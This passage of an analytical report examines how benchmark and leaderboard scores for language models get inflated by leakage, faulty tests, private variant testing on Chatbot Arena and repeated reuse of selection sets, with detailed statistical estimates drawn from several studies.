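### SWE-bench Verified since the audit

The paper appeared in November 2026, but its SWE-bench and Tau2 results date from February to April 2026, its AlpacaEval 2 and LiveBench results from 2025, and its WildBench results from August 2024. The estimates therefore describe the leaderboards at those times, and the leading models have changed since.

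Four days before Xu and colleagues took their February 27 snapshot, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, because models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training and many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

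Scores have nevertheless risen far beyond those in the audit. In June, R&D World (2026) listed developers' own results of 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0 for Claude Fable 5, 93.9 for Claude Mythos Preview and 88.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lead of 6.4 points over Opus 4.8 is more than three times the largest inflation estimate for this benchmark, so lucky selection among published entries cannot explain it. Its lead of 1.1 points over Mythos Preview is about one standard error and could easily be luck.

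These scores also make leakage a more serious concern than selection. A model that scores 95.5 percent fails only about 22 tasks, so it must pass at least about 60 of the 82 or more tasks that OpenAI considers faulty. The score alone does not show whether the model is good at working out what a badly written test expects or learned the expected answer in training.

SWE-bench's official website still listed Verified in mid-November 2026, but it now shows the Bash-only results by default. Those results use the same agent for every model, so nobody can pick the agent software that gives a model its highest score. The winner's curse remains, since the audit's estimate for Bash-only was 1.1 points, about the same as for the open competition. Willison welcomed the February update of the Bash-only results because the developers had not run the tests themselves, though he noted that such updates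 are infrequent.

Comparing old and new model versions on this leaderboard also requires checking that both used the same release of the agent. The SWE-bench maintainers warn that results from the agent's first and second major releases may not be comparable, because models issue commands differently in each. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports the research group's own tests. In February 2026, an upgrade to the agent software, test environments and token limits raised scores significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and stopped showing the older results by default.

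## The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders were able to count some of the model variants that developers tested on Chatbot Arena and then dropped. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues argued that a few large developers inflated their scores by privately testing many variants there and publishing only the best. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose own models compete on the site. The site's organizers, then called LMArena and now Arena, replied that private testing has very little effect on scores. The two sides' calculations conflict less than they seem to, because the paper's mostly measures real differences between variants, while the organizers' measures only luck.

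### How votes become scores

A visitor to the site types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The organizers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. It assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

and finds the scores that fit all the votes best. Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4 percent.

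A vote between two evenly matched models is close to a coin toss. From this, Singh and colleagues calculate that a model with n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Arena recently gave a margin of ±10 for a leading model with 4,273 votes and ±5 for one with 20,779. If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard errors are 5.1 and 2.6 points, close to the formula's 5.3 and 2.4.

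Each variant on the Arena gets its own prompts, opponents and voters, so the variants' errors are almost independent, unlike those of candidates tested on the same benchmark. Testing ten near-identical models therefore gives a developer ten chances at a lucky score.

According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an unreleased model submitted for private testing stayed in the voting under a codename until its score settled. A developer that entered several variants could see how each one did before deciding which to release. The votes that informed this choice also counted toward the released model's first public score, because the organizers published that score once the model had 2,000 votes from the start of testing. In benchmark terms, the private votes were the selection set, and only votes cast after the release could serve as a held-out set.

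### The case against private testing

Singh and colleagues looked for the hidden variants by collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, using prompts that asked the models who they were. They traced 64 private models to ten developers and could not identify another 14. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

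The count is approximate because it relies on what models say about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and four of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from only one or two replies. But LMArena does not dispute the number in its list of the paper's errors. It is less clear how many of the 27 were candidates for the same released model. Llama 4 launched as two models, Scout and Maverick, and some of the variants may have been versions of Scout or experiments that Meta never meant to release.

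The researchers could not see the private scores, so they simulated choosing the best variant. They drew the true scores of up to 50 variants from a bell curve centered on 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 100 points for testing ten variants. A more detailed appendix gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants, based on the same chart. These figures can't both be right, since testing more variants cannot lower the expected best score. The abstract of the later version, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, gives neither figure.

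The researchers also ran an experiment on Chatbot Arena itself. In March 2025, they entered Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the organizers that both entries were the same model. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release based on Cohere's internal tests. Those scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

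Singh and colleagues conclude that a developer can outrank a competitor with a stronger family of models if the developer knows that it can test many variants and the competitor does not. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

### The organizers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects first to the simulation. The size of the gain depends entirely on the spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Nothing in the result comes from the Arena's votes or rules. The organizers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation that starts from real Arena data and enters the same model many times. After 50 entries with 3,000 votes each, the best score was only about 11 points too high.

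The organizers also point out that a released model keeps collecting votes. The new votes played no part in choosing it, so its early luck affects its score less and less, and the bias eventually falls to zero.

Their third argument is that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job", as the technical note puts it. If one variant is really better than the others, finding it helps the developer and everyone who uses the model. Singh and colleagues count this improvement as part of the distortion in their simulation, but the organizers consider it a benefit.

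As for favoritism, LMArena says that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena dates its policy on unreleased models to March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted the passage on anonymous testing that April, so the practice was public knowledge. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one had not made this clear, and a small laboratory could have read it and entered only one model.

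### How much of the gain is luck

The organizers' figure of 11 points is a little lower than the expected-maximum formula predicts. The highest of 50 independent draws lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so an 11-point bias implies a standard error of about 5 points. The theoretical standard error for 3,000 votes is 6.3 points, which gives a bias of about 14 points.

In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate the same case, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and get 17.7 points. They use the approximation √(2 ln 50), which is about 2.8, while the exact value is 2.25. With the exact value, their method also gives 14 points. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone therefore differ by only a few points.

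The number of votes matters more than this disagreement. The next table shows, in points, how far the best score exceeds the winner's true score when all the variants are equally good.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 2,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 8 |

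LMArena assumed 3,000 votes in its calculation, but it was publishing scores after 2,000. With 2,000 votes, the highest score among 50 equally good variants would be about 17 points too high. With 27 variants, the number that Singh and colleagues attribute to Meta, it would be 16 points too high, or less if the variants differed in quality or competed for more than one place.

The experiment with two copies of Aya-Vision-8B is consistent with this. Singh and colleagues reported the scores without intervals, but LMArena gave them as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± roughly 20. The standard error of the difference is a better test of consistency than overlap between the intervals, and it is about 17 points if these are 95 percent intervals. The gap was 15 or 17 points, depending on whose figure for the lower score is right, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

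LMArena is therefore correct that the gap is ordinary noise, but such noise creates the winner's curse, so this doesn't refute Singh and colleagues. The two entries were the same model, so a developer that published the higher score would have gained about eight points over their average without improving the model. The experiment shows the effect, but one pair is far too few to measure its usual size. The margins of error were also wide, equivalent to roughly 600 to 1,200 votes per copy under the formula, so most gaps between identical models with 3,000 votes should be smaller.

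An 11-point gain, which LMArena calls "minimal", can change a model's ranking considerably, even though it raises the model's chance of winning a vote only from 50 to 51.6 percent, which few users would notice. On the leaderboard of November 22, 2026, which Arena (2026) calculated from 9.2 million votes on 427 models, the tenth-placed model scored 1501 and the third 1512. Eleven extra points would have brought the tenth model level with the third. They would also have put the second model, which trailed the first by seven points, in first place.

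### How much of the gain is real

Singh and colleagues argue in an appendix that identical variants are unrealistic. Real variants differ in quality, so the gain from picking the best one does not vanish however many votes arrive. This is the closest the paper comes to answering the organizers. In their example, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and they put the resulting "bias" at about 56 points.

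Most of that is not bias, meaning a score above the model's true performance. Hu and Tang's formula separates the two parts, and the table applies it to 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, for different amounts of real spread.

| Real spread between variants, in points | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
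| 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

With a spread of 20 points, the winner leads by 47 points, of which 43 are real and only four would disappear with fresh votes. The paper's figure of 56 again comes from the rough approximation. A wide spread makes private testing more valuable to a developer and also makes the published score more accurate.

The organizers are therefore right that the simulation mixes two effects, and that the larger one is not an error in the score. They are also right that the simulation's spread between variants is arbitrary. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between them, and the paper gives no evidence for one that large.

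The only direct evidence is the pair of Aya-Vision-32B variants, whose scores differed by 38 points. If their margins of error were like those of the smaller model, that gap is a little over twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real. Taken at face value, it suggests a spread of around 25 points. That is much closer to the appendix's 20 than to 65, but an estimate from a single pair could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Singh and colleagues also describe the two scores as the extremes of what they observed, which would make the gap larger than is typical.

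A real difference between models can still mislead readers who use the leaderboard to compare developers. Suppose two companies have equally good training methods, and the scores of their variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. One company tests 20 variants on the Arena and releases the best, while the other releases one at random. The first will lead by nearly 40 points on average, and almost all of that lead will be a true difference between the two released models. As with a lucky training seed, the lead matters to customers but is no evidence that the first company has better methods. Yet the scores influence how people judge billions of dollars of investment, according to Willison.

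Arena scores measure how much the site's voters like a model's answers, so a variant can earn its score fairly and still be no better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues note that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters and that its users lean toward software developers, so its questions differ from those that many businesses care about.

Besides letting a developer select its best variant, private testing gives it the prompts that visitors send to its variants, which it can use in training. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model in which Arena conversations made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, these versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. Their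 scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9, so the training did not make them better in general.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so it cannot show a gain on the Arena. The objection is fair, and the abstract of the conference version specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard. But if training on Arena prompts does help on the live site, new votes will not remove the advantage, because new voters ask similar questions.

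### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on the Arena. The launch text, which Willison reproduces, attributes the score to "an experimental chat version". *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model that the public could download was a different version.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the downloadable Maverick to the site. It said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the ranked model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

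This fall from 2nd to 32nd is poor evidence of the winner's curse, though people often cite it as proof that private testing inflates scores, because the two rankings belong to different models. Luck among 27 equally good variants would add around 13 to 16 points, and the rest of the experimental model's score may have been accurate, since voters did prefer its answers. The announcement misled readers by putting that score next to another model's name, a problem that more votes on the experimental model would not have revealed.

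The 30-place fall may also make the drop in score look larger than it was. The Decoder cautions that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

### The rules in 2026

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to start labeling a released model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

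Arena eventually adopted a broader and less precise rule. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels every model that was tested anonymously before release "preliminary", even if the developer tested only one. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy does not specify how many.

The number matters if the private votes stay in the total, as the wording of the policy suggests. Suppose the best of 50 equally good variants has 3,000 private votes and a score that is 14 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the private votes still make up three-fifths of the total, and the score is about 9 points too high. The error falls to 2 points only after 17,000 new votes. Leading models collect that many, so the organizers are right that the bias fades, but it is largest at launch, when the developer announces the score.

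Developers may still test several variants in private. Arena collects votes on each one until it has at least 1,000 or the developer withdraws it, and shows the results only to the developer. Once testing of a public model has begun, the developer can't stop it or suppress the result. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing any score, a published limit on the number of variants, and disclosure of how many a developer had tried. The policy requires none of these for unreleased models, so a reader who sees the "preliminary" label can't tell whether the model was the only candidate or the best of 30.

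The rules are stricter about what happened in the Maverick case. A developer can get a score onto the leaderboard shortly before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, has the same requirement. That version also let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for a public model under test, which gave them one more setting to tune. The current policy does not mention this option.

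Changes to the scoring can also affect comparisons between versions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May the site began counting votes from a new kind of battle, created by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. These votes favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one already in the conversation, so Arena corrected for both. It warned that some scores would shift as it added votes from earlier months. Scores from the same day's leaderboard are therefore a more reliable measure of the gain between two versions than scores from their launch announcements.

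Arena could immediately eliminate the selection bias from private votes by counting only votes cast after a model's release. It already restricted votes by date for another model in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its specialized leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. A model's score at launch would be noisier, with a standard error of about 11 points after the first 1,000 public votes.

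## What happens when one benchmark decides many versions

Chatbot Arena collects new prompts and votes for every model, but a developer that relies on a fixed benchmark reuses the same questions for each version. The developer tries a change, scores the changed model, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The changed model then becomes the baseline for the next change. Any luck the baseline had on those questions stays in its score for the next comparison.

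Suppose none of the changes makes a real difference and the scores vary independently. The first change has an even chance of beating the original. The second has to beat both earlier scores, which happens one time in three, and the third succeeds one time in four. After 25 useless changes, the developer will have accepted about 2.9 on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26), and after 99, about 4.2, each of which looks like progress. The final score after 99 changes is the highest of 100, so it is about 2.5 standard errors too high, the same as if the developer had tested all 100 candidates at once.

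Reuse can do more damage than that if the developer also learns from the individual questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst uses held-out data to find which individual attributes correlate with the right answer, combines them into a classifier, and tests it on the same data. The score is too high because the classifier combines many small chance correlations. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, because the same data would still be used both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier. A team that reads its model's failures on a benchmark and fixes them one at a time runs a similar risk.

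### Twenty rounds on the same questions

Hu and Tang measured how far scores drift from true performance in such a cycle. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best of the four replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stayed the same for the whole run. Another 600 questions served as the held-out set.

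The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer required), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (solving school mathematics problems). Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

Hu and Tang's first, exploratory runs had only three seeds per configuration and took the examples of failures from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more information and also made the score more precise. For the main study, they wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first run, took the examples from a separate pool, drew new held-out questions, and ran each main configuration with eight new seeds. They list their deviations from the plan, such as finishing the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. They also found that 12 TREC questions appeared in both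 the held-out set and the remaining pool, but removing those questions did not change the main conclusions.

The next table shows the results of a simple rule: keep whatever scores better. The real gain is the improvement on held-out questions, and the inflation is the amount by which the final instruction's score is too high, both in points.

| Model size and task | Real gain with 16 questions | with 64 | with 256 | Inflation with 16 questions | with 64 | with 256 |
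|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 they were 1 to 5 points too high. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77, where the selection score rose by 12.5 points in the 16-question runs while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions did not fix the inflation. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote them for the smallest model, real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but the final score was still 22 points too high with 16 questions.

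The other hypotheses had less support. A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K. The exploratory runs had also shown a real loss of accuracy on Banking77, but it did not reappear.

Early progress is easy when starting from one bare sentence, but a developer's current version may already be good. Hu and Tang therefore gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs and let it continue from there. With 16 questions, selection scores rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, selection scores rose by 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8.

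Those figures come from four seeds in a follow-up to the preregistered study. Hu and Tang added four more seeds after seeing these results, which makes the combined significance tests hard to interpret. But the new seeds showed much the same pattern, and the next table includes all eight.

It also covers two established tools for improving prompts. GEPA examines a prompt's failures, rewrites the prompt, and returns the candidate with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Here, GEPA started from the best program it had produced earlier, and MIPROv2 started from one sentence.

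| Method and task | Measured gain with 16 questions | Real gain | Measured gain with 256 questions | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B rewriting its instruction, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B rewriting its instruction, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
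| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions in both cases, so its TREC results show that a noisy test leads to worse choices as well as inflated scores. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set. The small set let it build about ten times as many programs with the same number of evaluations, which seems to have made up for the less reliable choices. GEPA's developers report results on separate test questions, so the 25-point figures cast doubt on its validation scores, not its published gains.

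The selection formula also underestimated how inflated GEPA's validation scores were. Where the inflation was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted, perhaps because GEPA builds new candidates from earlier candidates that scored best on the same questions.

### Lock-in

In the preregistered runs with 16 questions, the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. The inflation kept growing, but more slowly. A current version with a lucky score is hard to beat, because every later candidate is compared with that inflated score. If the score is 10 points too high, a candidate that is really 5 points better and has average luck will look 5 points worse, and the developer will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It is weaker when the candidates are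 small edits of the current version, since they will tend to get the same questions right and so share some of its luck.

The size of the errors fits this account. With 16 questions, the gains accepted in the first round were 9.1 points too high on average, almost exactly what Hu and Tang's model predicts for a fresh test. Once the current version had won an earlier round, the error fell to 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7.

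Lock-in may not have made the runs miss many real improvements. In exploratory runs with 256 questions, 61 percent of candidates outscored the current version in the first round, but only 1.7 percent did in rounds 11 to 20. About 16 percent of those late candidates did better on the held-out set, but most of these were less than 1.8 points better, which is within that set's error, so many may not have been real improvements. The share that improved by more than 1.8 points fell from 32 percent in the first round to 2.3 percent in the late rounds, about as fast as the share that outscored the current version. Both declines may be mostly because the model produced fewer good candidates over time.

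Drawing new selection questions every round would prevent lock-in, but it gave worse results when Hu and Tang tried it in one setting with three seeds. The runs accepted 33 changes instead of 16, a larger share of them were harmful, and the final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison is rough because the runs with new questions also had fewer usable rewrites. Still, lock-in can be useful when most proposed changes do harm, as they did here. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the instruction they would have replaced.

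### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A developer could instead demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that compares the candidate with the current version on the questions that only one of them gets right. A score starts at 1, grows by half each time the candidate wins and shrinks by half each time it loses. The rule accepts the candidate as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5⁸ is about 26). If the candidate is no better than the current version, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds whenever the test stops, so clear cases can end early.

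ZayxShawn tested the keep-if-better rule on small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts changed over many rounds, using 40 questions to select changes and 120 separate ones to check them. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. The rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them brought no gain on the separate questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement, as did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions, so the benefit came from requiring evidence for each change rather than from PACE's betting scheme.

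In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of real accuracy under the keep-if-better rule, but the larger models showed no clear loss.

That is far more than the three or four useless changes calculated at the start of this section, probably because the current version answered the questions again each round and so lost the lucky answers that had helped it win. Hu and Tang stored and reused each instruction's answers, so its lucky answers continued to count, and they accepted fewer than three changes in each of their 16-question runs.

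Hu and Tang also compared several acceptance rules. One was a standard paired test at the 5 percent significance level. Another chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. A third used a pilot study to estimate how often changes help and by how much, and accepted a candidate only if it was probably a real improvement.

Strict rules did help with single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average keep-if-better decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28. Hu and Tang tested the published form of PACE only on single decisions. It raised real accuracy by just 0.02 points, because 16 questions rarely produce enough wins.

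Over whole runs, none of the strict rules beat keep-if-better. With 16 questions, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points lower and the two-halves rule 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, the paired test produced 7.4 points less real gain than keep-if-better with the smaller model and 12.3 points less with the larger one. With so few questions, it accepts only very lopsided results, such as five wins and no losses or seven wins and one loss. In eight runs of the smaller model, it accepted two changes, while keep-if-better accepted 22, most of which were real improvements.

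Lock-in may also explain why rules that worked on single decisions brought no benefit over whole runs. When luck has inflated the current version's score, a new version already has to beat that inflated score, so an extra threshold prevents fewer mistakes. The usual guarantees also no longer hold once a developer picks the best of four candidates before testing and then reuses the questions.

These results are compatible with ZayxShawn's. The planted improvement in the PACE experiments raised scores by more than 50 points, enough to pass even a very strict test. When ZayxShawn reduced it to about 18 points, PACE runs gained 14 on average and keep-if-better runs gained the full 18. On TREC the improvement came in several smaller steps, and a strict test on 16 questions rejected many of them. The better rule therefore depends on how often a developer's changes really help.

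### Gains in a model that never changed

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of training on its own answers and gave an untrained copy the same tests. On 200 mathematics problems, with one answer each at temperature 0, the untrained copy appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six others between two tests. Most of these changes came from the way the inference software grouped requests. When the researchers sent the requests one at a time, the number of changed results fell from 16 to 4.

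Sampling more answers per problem did not remove every false gain. The untrained copy failed all of its first 128 attempts at 25 of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics exams. In another 128 attempts, it solved seven of those 25 at least once. A common measure of progress would count these as new abilities. The effect comes mainly from noise and from singling out problems the model had failed, and involves no choice among candidates. But a rule that keeps a new version whenever it scores better would reward such changes.

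Choosing the best of several training runs would have inflated the gains further. One method trained the model on the answers that most of its own attempts agreed on. Three runs with different seeds changed its AIME accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. With 128 answers per problem, random variation in the answers gives a standard error of less than half a point, so the three models really did differ on these 60 problems. A developer that kept the best run would announce a gain of 3.3 points from a method that averaged 0.8. Training on answers from a stronger model raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points with every seed, so choosing the best run could not have created that gain.

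Readers of research on self-improving systems often can't tell which kind of gain a study reports. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60 percent reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22 percent checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models and found that separating selection from evaluation can change whether a tuned prompt appears to beat the default, which can affect the choice of prompt.

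### From prompts to released models

The most dramatic of these results do not apply to flagship releases, because no developer chooses a flagship model with 16 questions. The 256-question runs, which inflated scores by 1 to 5 points, are closer to practice. If that inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a 500-question benchmark would leave scores about 1 to 3.5 points too high after 20 rounds with four candidates each. This is a rough guess, since Hu and Tang studied only written instructions, used models of up to 27 billion parameters, and included no agent or coding tasks.

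Several differences should make the effect smaller for model releases. Developers usually average many benchmarks, which cancels out some of the luck. Their proposed changes are probably better than a small model's rewrites of its own prompt, so more of each measured gain should be real. A newly trained base model also doesn't keep the answers its predecessor got right by luck, although developers may reuse a data mixture that happens to suit the benchmark.

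Other differences could make the inflation larger. Agents' scores contain more answer noise, and Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger winner's curse when that noise differs between candidates. A developer may also use the same benchmark far more than 20 times while adjusting data, training settings and agent software.

The slowing growth of inflation should generalize more reliably than its size, because it arises from the fact that each new version has to beat the previous version's score. When one benchmark decides a long series of versions, the early gains should be the most exaggerated. Later scores are still too high, but each new gain adds less to the error. A developer may also see its scores level off and conclude that progress has stopped, when part of the reason is that the current version is hard to beat on those particular questions.

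### Old benchmarks with new questions

The strongest evidence that reuse does little harm comes from image recognition. Researchers had been tuning models on two collections of labeled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They used the original image sources and labeling instructions. Every model in their main comparison scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

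Those drops were smallest for the newest models. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If reuse had caused the drops, the newest models should have fallen the most, because they came after the most tuning on the old tests.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. One used the images that labelers had most often picked as good examples of their category, and models scored about 2 points higher on it than on the original test. Choosing the images differently moved average scores by 14 points, far more than selection among models could plausibly have done.

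The experiment is better evidence about gains than about scores. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test could have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, and subtracting one score from another would cancel that inflation. A harder test can also spread scores further apart, because the best models had little room to improve on the old one. This wider spread could hide a small amount of inflation in the best models' scores.

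*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder questions by using 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle normally splits each test at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Public and private scores matched closely in 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and the organizers of the remaining one confirmed a problem with how they had split the data.

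The winner's curse should be strongest among the entries with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth separately. In the four competitions with the most entries, the public and private scores of these top entries differed by about one point at most, and in one case the private scores were higher. In many competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the top entries. Some overfitting therefore probably occurred, but its effect was small.

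*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem with reused tests, and emphasizes that models kept their rank order on new data. A stable order helps people choose a model, but the scores can all be too high without changing that order.

Retests of language models have given more mixed results. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of school math problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of open models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests leakage. Hochlehnert and colleagues more recently compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and also found drops, but the newer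 exam may have been harder. Neither comparison isolates the effect of selection, since neither includes the candidates the developers rejected.

### Why some benchmarks survive reuse

The number of questions explains much of the apparent conflict. At a score of 70 percent, the standard error is 11.5 points with 16 questions, 2 points with 500, and 0.2 points with the 50,000 images that ImageNet researchers usually test on. The Kaggle competition with the most entries had 35,247, and its public test had 249,344 examples. Even if all those entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the best public score would have been less than half a point too high. The formula therefore predicts the small effects that Roelofs and colleagues found. It also fits two of their exceptions, a competition with a public test of 90 examples and another with about 4,000 recordings from seven people.

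The real differences between the models were also large. On ImageNet, AlexNet scored 56.5 percent and the best model Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9, a gap of 26.4 points that grew to 28.2 on the new images. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the retest confirms a decade of progress. At the top of the ranking, the first and fourth models were only 0.4 points apart on the old test. On the new one, both scored 72.2 to the nearest tenth, but the former fourth-placed model ranked first and the former leader ranked third. With 10,000 new images, the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the retest can't show whether the original lead was luck.

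Similarity between models helps too, though probably less. Recht and colleagues noticed that many of the CIFAR-10 models made the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues later measured how often models agreed on ImageNet, and that level of agreement would reduce the selection bias by a little over a third. Recht and colleagues also suggest that researchers may unintentionally protect a benchmark by paying attention only to clear improvements. Their experiment could not show which explanation matters more.

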